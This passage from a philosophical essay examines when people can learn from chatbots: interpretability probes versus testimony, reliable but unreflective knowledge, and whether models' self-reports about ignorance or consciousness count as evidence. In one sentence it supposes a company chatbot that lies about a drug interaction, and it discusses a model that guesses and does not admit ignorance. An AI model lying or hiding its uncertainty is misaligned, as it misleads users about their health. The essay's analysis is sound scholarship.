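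A probe reading would not be testimony even if the state it detects were a belief. Imagine a scanner that could read a pharmacist's beliefs from his brain. It shows that he believes grapefruit juice is dangerous with simvastatin, and someone who sees the result concludes that it probably is, because pharmacists are usually right about such things. That person has learned from the pharmacist's belief but not from his testimony, since he hasn't told them anything.

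An instrument can also succeed where a witness fails. If a juice company's chatbot lied about the interaction, the woman could learn nothing by taking its word, but a good probe might still reveal that the juice was dangerous. A probe can help with an honest model that guesses too much as well. The first model's answers were right 87 per cent of the time. Suppose that a probe finds the truth-tracking state active for 95 per cent of its right answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones (again, figures for illustration). When the state is active, the probability that the answer is right is

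(0.87 × 0.95) / (0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.10),

or about 98 per cent. Reading the probe makes up for most of what she lost because the model didn't admit its ignorance. At present she would need the company's help, since outsiders can't read the activations of the leading chatbots. If a company displayed the probe's score beside each answer, its users could treat the sentence as something they had been told and the score as a gauge.

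### Reliability without reasons

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that something important is missing even when a source is reliable and the user has some reason to rely on it. Hila borrows Sosa's distinction between *animal knowledge*, which comes from a reliable process, and *reflective knowledge*, which also requires grasping why the belief is well founded. For example, someone can accept that some infinities are larger than others because mathematicians say so, or she can follow the proof. Hila thinks that language models have something like animal knowledge, but that they have no access to the reasons that support what they produce and can't weigh evidence for themselves. On this account, they reliably pass on information that people have already justified.

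That describes the grapefruit warning fairly well, but not the chatbot that combined two papers to give advice about a new drug, because no person had justified its conclusion in advance. Hila accepts that models can find new patterns but holds that people have to explain and check them before they count as knowledge.

The lack of reflective justification need not matter much to the woman. She has never read the studies on CYP3A4, and she could learn about the interaction from a pharmacist without reading them. Hila accepts that everyone has to take most things on trust, but argues that this is safe only if people apply the highest standards in their own fields and keep judging the reliability of their sources in others. The danger is greater if pharmacists also start learning about drug interactions from chatbots without examining the reasons, because there might be nobody left who could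 explain why a warning was right or notice that it was wrong.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026) ask less of the systems themselves. They agree with reliabilists that an AI system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth or having intentions, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. But they also want more than a good record before people trust such a system, including claims that others can test. One can agree with both Marchal and colleagues and Hila, because they are concerned mainly with what people can get from a system, and Hila with what the system itself has.

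The woman can also ask her chatbot why she should avoid the juice. If it explains how the juice blocks the enzyme, she can check the explanation and gain some reflective justification of her own, even if the explanation played no part in producing the original warning. If she asks how the chatbot knows about the enzyme, the reply is a claim about the chatbot, which she can't check on the drug's label.

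### What a model reports about itself

Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a model's report about its own states as evidence of those states. The *reference condition* requires the report to be about the system that produces it. The *causation condition* requires the report to depend on the state it describes. Human speakers normally meet both. When a man says "I have a headache," "I" refers to him, and he says it partly because his head hurts.

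The models that Šekrst studied did not meet both conditions. After only the first stage of training, their reports failed the reference condition. Even a model with later training described a typical human day when asked to write its own diary. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it wrote like one in only 12 of 25 entries. After the later training, the models' self-reports still depended heavily on the framing of the question. Removing the formatting that marks each speaker's turn changed those reports more than any deliberate rewording did. Šekrst concludes that the reports are highly informative about the training text but are not evidence of the states they describe. This applies equally to a trained denial of consciousness and a trained claim to be conscious.

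These models were small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, and Šekrst acknowledges that the results don't settle what larger ones would do. If a model's reports stayed the same across different framings, that would count against the conclusion, unless training had simply produced that consistency.

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella argues that people treat chatbots inconsistently because they accept, dispute and cite a chatbot's answers on most subjects but dismiss what it says about its own inner states. Šekrst's conditions partly answer this critique, because they apply to both kinds of statement. If the chatbot's words mean anything, "grapefruit juice" in the grapefruit warning refers to the juice. The warning also depends on the real interaction, through the pharmacologists who measured it and the people who wrote about it. A report of an inner state may have no such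 connection to the state, so someone can consistently believe the warning and discount the report.

Coming from training is not enough reason to discount the report, since the warning came from training too. The important question is whether the training text depended on the fact in question. People wrote that grapefruit juice is dangerous with simvastatin because they had found out that it was. But as Šekrst notes, nobody checks a model's inner states when choosing the example dialogues in which an assistant denies being conscious. Petruzella's charge does apply to anyone who quotes those denials as evidence while dismissing claims to the contrary, and to anyone who rejects every self-report without considering whether some might meet the conditions.

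"I don't know" is a promising candidate because we can compare it with the model's performance. If a model usually says it when it would have answered wrongly, and rarely when it would have answered correctly, the report probably depends on something in the model that tracks whether it can answer. No similar check exists for reports of consciousness. A researcher could test the causation condition more directly by changing the state that seems to mark a question as one the model can't answer. If the model then stopped saying "I don't know" and began to guess, its reports of ignorance would very likely depend on that state, and users would have better reason to take its word when it says it doesn't know.
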